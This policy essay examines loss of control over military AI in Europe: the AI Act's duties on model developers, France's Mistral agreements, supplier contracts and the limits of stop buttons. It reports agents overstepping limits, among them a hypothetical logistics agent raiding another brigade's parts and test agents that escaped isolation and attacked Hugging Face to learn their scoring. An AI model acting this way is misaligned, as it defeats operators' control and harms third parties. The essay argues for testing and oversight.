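In the simplest case of loss of control, a machine malfunctions and does harm before people can react. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and killed nine soldiers before anyone could stop it. The cause was most likely mechanical, but faulty software could do the same. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun that shoots down missiles, fires about 70 rounds a second. If it locked on to a friendly helicopter and its operator took three seconds to cut the power, it would fire about 200 rounds in that time.

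An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks by itself, can also break its instructions to reach its goal. Suppose an army tells a logistics agent to have 90% of a brigade's vehicles ready by Friday and to leave other units' stocks alone. The spare parts are late, so the agent gets into another brigade's ordering system and redirects that brigade's parts. The operators have a stop button, but their screen shows more vehicles becoming ready every day, so they see no reason to press it.

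Gradual dependence can arise without the software misbehaving. A headquarters might introduce planning software when it has 40 staff who can organise an airlift by hand. Ten years later it might have 12 staff, none of whom has ever done so. The software still responds to every command, including the command to stop, but if the staff stop it, they can't organise the airlift themselves.

### Agents that ignored their instructions

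In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

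Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, which OpenAI had not intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Together they did things that none could have done alone, so stopping a single agent might have made little difference.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part, and their assigned task was hacking. But a military cyber unit would give its agents similar tasks. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they say that any important removal is disclosed in it.

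The UK government's AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour. In ten test runs, it recorded 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The institute published its account in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of similar incidents that month.

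None of these incidents took place in an army. European armed forces do not appear to have published a comparable investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how often AI agents in these forces act against instructions.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act excludes military AI systems, but it regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that contain them. The European Commission says that an AI agent is a system that typically contains at least one such model, and that both sets of rules apply to agents. Even if the military exclusion removes the duties on the system, the duties on the model may remain.

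The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission, providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

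A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, including loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception and resistance to goal changes among the possible sources.

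Signatories must assess these risks throughout a model's life. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a measure that lets them proceed with developing or using a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have five days to tell the Commission's AI Office if a model may have caused a serious cybersecurity breach, for example by copying itself off the company's servers, and ten days if it may have led to a death.

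Schwab and colleagues compared 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. European armies can benefit from this requirement without being subject to the Act. If a developer finds that its model deceives users and corrects this before release, the correction also helps an army that buys the model.

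The benefit has limits. A developer will rarely test a model inside a military network, with access to real ammunition orders or drone controls. It also sends its safety report to the AI Office, not to defence ministries, so a ministry that wants the full report would have to ask for it in the contract.

### Whether the duties reach a model made for armies

Lawyers can read the Act in two ways. On a literal reading, the military exclusion leaves the duties on models in place because Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) covers both systems and models, so the lawmakers knew how to exempt models when they wanted to. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* likewise exempts research on a "system or model" before release, but its military exemption covers only "systems" designed exclusively for military purposes.

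On a broader reading, the exclusion also covers models made only for armed forces. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with national security tasks. It would be odd if the Commission had no authority over a targeting system but could demand test results for the model that runs it. A government could also invoke Article 346 TFEU to keep those results secret.

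In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) argue that the treaties did not require lawmakers to exempt military systems on grounds of sovereignty. They rely on the Court of Justice's *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, which limited the national security exception. The judgment is weaker evidence of what lawmakers meant by the exemption they chose to write.

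The literal reading is convincing for a model that civilians also buy. For a model that only armies can buy, the broader reading seems at least as strong. The Court does not appear to have ruled on the point. The result depends on how an army obtains its model:

| How the army obtains the model | Literal reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the same model as civilian customers | The developer has the full duties | The same |
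| The developer adapts its own model for the army | The duties also cover the adapted version | The duties cover only the civilian version |
| The ministry adapts the model | The developer answers for the original, and the ministry only for a very large change | The developer answers for the original |
| A company makes a model only for armies | The duties apply if the model is general-purpose and on the EU market | No duties |
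| The ministry trains a model for itself | Probably no duties | No duties |

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* summarises the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which somebody who adapts a model becomes its provider, as a rule, only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A ministry that retrained the model on classified images with 10^23 operations would use a hundredth of the threshold. The Act would not require anyone to test the new version, although retraining can weaken a model's safeguards.

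A general-purpose model that a ministry trains and keeps to itself probably also falls outside the Act because the ministry never places it on the market. That is the only trigger for general-purpose models in Article 2(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces. The Article also covers "putting into service", but only for AI systems. Pistillo argues that this phrase can include a developer's own use of a system, which would bring some systems that companies never release within the Act.

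The same gap matters for companies. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. Most of the rest apparently came from a model that OpenAI used internally. An army with early access to a model like that might use it before the developer had completed the checks the Act requires for a public release.

The law firm Lutz Abel says in *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products* that many defence companies overestimate how far exemptions like the military exclusion protect them. A start-up that sells one model to both hospitals and armies still has the duties of a model provider, even if its military contract is secret.

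### How France obtains its models

France has the broadest known arrangement in the EU between armed forces and a developer of language models. Its defence AI agency, AMIAD, reached a first agreement with Mistral in March 2025. According to the Ministère des Armées, the agreement covered research on robotics, automation and models that run inside equipment, and the adaptation of some products for the forces.

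A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025 (Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*). It gives all the armed forces and several public bodies linked to the ministry access to Mistral's models, software and services. One of these bodies is the Atomic Energy Commission (Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The commission also designs France's nuclear warheads, though this does not mean it uses the models for that work.

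The AI Act's duties probably apply to Mistral's general models because civilians use them too. Whether the strictest duties apply depends on each model's size. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law on frontier models, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower. A version that Mistral adapts for a French armoured vehicle is harder to classify because the two readings differ on this case.

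France is also making it faster to buy such models. In June 2026 it declared defence AI an essential security interest, defining it as AI built into systems that make it possible to use or suppress force. In *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), the ministry says exceptional procurement procedures can cut delays from months to weeks where necessary. The document discusses speed and trusted suppliers at length but mentions no tests for whether an agent follows orders. The ministry may require such tests elsewhere, but a purchase completed in weeks leaves little time for them.

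La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to get European funding for Arcadia, its command-and-control programme with Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project was too French for the time being. A grant from the European Defence Fund would have subjected Arcadia to an outside ethics review. If France funds the programme by itself, it can decide who examines it without answering to anyone else.

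### Suppliers' terms of use

A developer can also set limits in its contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted access, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and that a federal judge blocked the designation. The think tank concludes that the most important decisions about the safety of military AI are being made through contract clauses and in American courts.

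Terms of use can therefore work as rules, and can be stronger than many political declarations, because a supplier can refuse to deliver. However, they bind only that supplier's customers, and the supplier can change them in the next contract. If a ministry runs the model on its own classified servers, the supplier may be unable to see how officers use it or to switch it off. Mistral has also published some models under licences that allow almost any use, so an army could download one without negotiating.

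Anthropic's two limits concern what people do with a model, so neither would stop an agent that pursues a permitted task by forbidden means, such as the logistics agent that takes another brigade's parts. A contract could address this by requiring the supplier to test whether the adapted version disobeys instructions and to warn the ministry if another customer reports a problem. France and Mistral do not appear to have published any such clause.

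Strict terms also have a drawback for an army that depends on the supplier. If a dispute like Anthropic's broke out during a war, a headquarters could lose access to the model it used to plan its supplies.

### Beyond the stop button

The European Parliament's 2021 resolution, NATO's governability principle and the European Defence Agency's guidance all call for a way to stop an AI system. None of them goes as far as the code of practice does for civilian models:

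| Text | Stopping the system | Tests for deception | Incident reports | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution | A person can correct, halt or disable it at all times | None | None | Regular audits of high-risk AI by an independent authority |
| NATO's AI strategy | Users can disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour | None | None | None |
| European Defence Agency guidance | The same, with automatic monitors and backup systems | No specific test | Suggests counting security incidents, with no duty to report them | None required |
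| AI Act's code of practice | Developers assess the risk that people can no longer shut the model down | Part of the assessment of loss of control | To the AI Office, within days | Normally required |

Parliament's demand is the broadest. NATO's principle also includes the ability to detect unintended consequences, without which a stop button is little use. The European Defence Agency gives engineers the most practical help. Its automatic monitor could stop the Goalkeeper much faster than a sailor could, if it detected the mistake.

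These clauses offer much less protection against an agent that misleads its operators. NATO proposes security audits that "stress-test" AI to guard against interference by hostile states and groups, not deception by the system itself. The European Defence Fund's questionnaire is slightly more relevant because it gives "covert or deceptive AI" as an example of other ethical issues that applicants may have to address. Germany's defence ministry lists the risk that a system changes its goals unnoticed. It requires validation by specialists who were not directly involved in development, but they may still work for the ministry that wants the system.

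A useful test would look like real work to the agent. In a copy of the army's network, testers could give the agent an impossible task and a forbidden shortcut, then count how often it takes the shortcut and how often it reports failure. They would have to repeat the test after every retraining. The result would still be uncertain if the agent identified the task as a possible test, so the army would also need to limit which systems the agent can reach in real use.

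Without incident reporting, one army may not learn from another's mistakes. If an AI agent used by the French army redirected spare parts against its orders, no European rule would clearly oblige France to warn Denmark, even if the Danish forces used the same model. The AI Act may not require a report either, because it defines a serious incident by what an AI system does and excludes military systems. The model's developer might never hear about the incident.

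The METR investigation suggests what an independent evaluator would need. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, then invited them back twice. The first time, it clarified how it had put the data together and let them run more experiments. The second time, it gave them a more complete set of data. A defence ministry would have to keep similar records, but it could then give evaluators with security clearance the same access and let them publish only general findings.

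A stop button does not reduce dependence on AI or its suppliers, and the rules do little to address it. The European Defence Agency wants operators to train enough to keep their skills, and France's ethics committee wants soldiers to practise fighting without AI. The French ministry says it must control the dependencies it accepts. According to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), the ministry's procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that it can add AI from start-ups or AMIAD. This would make suppliers easier to replace.

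Replacing one supplier's software with another's does not preserve the skill of planning an airlift by hand. If European allies learn to use advanced models without the United States, as ICDS wants, they will depend less on American companies but perhaps more on AI. An army could measure its dependence on AI by switching off its planning software without warning for two days of an exercise and counting how many convoys still leave on time.
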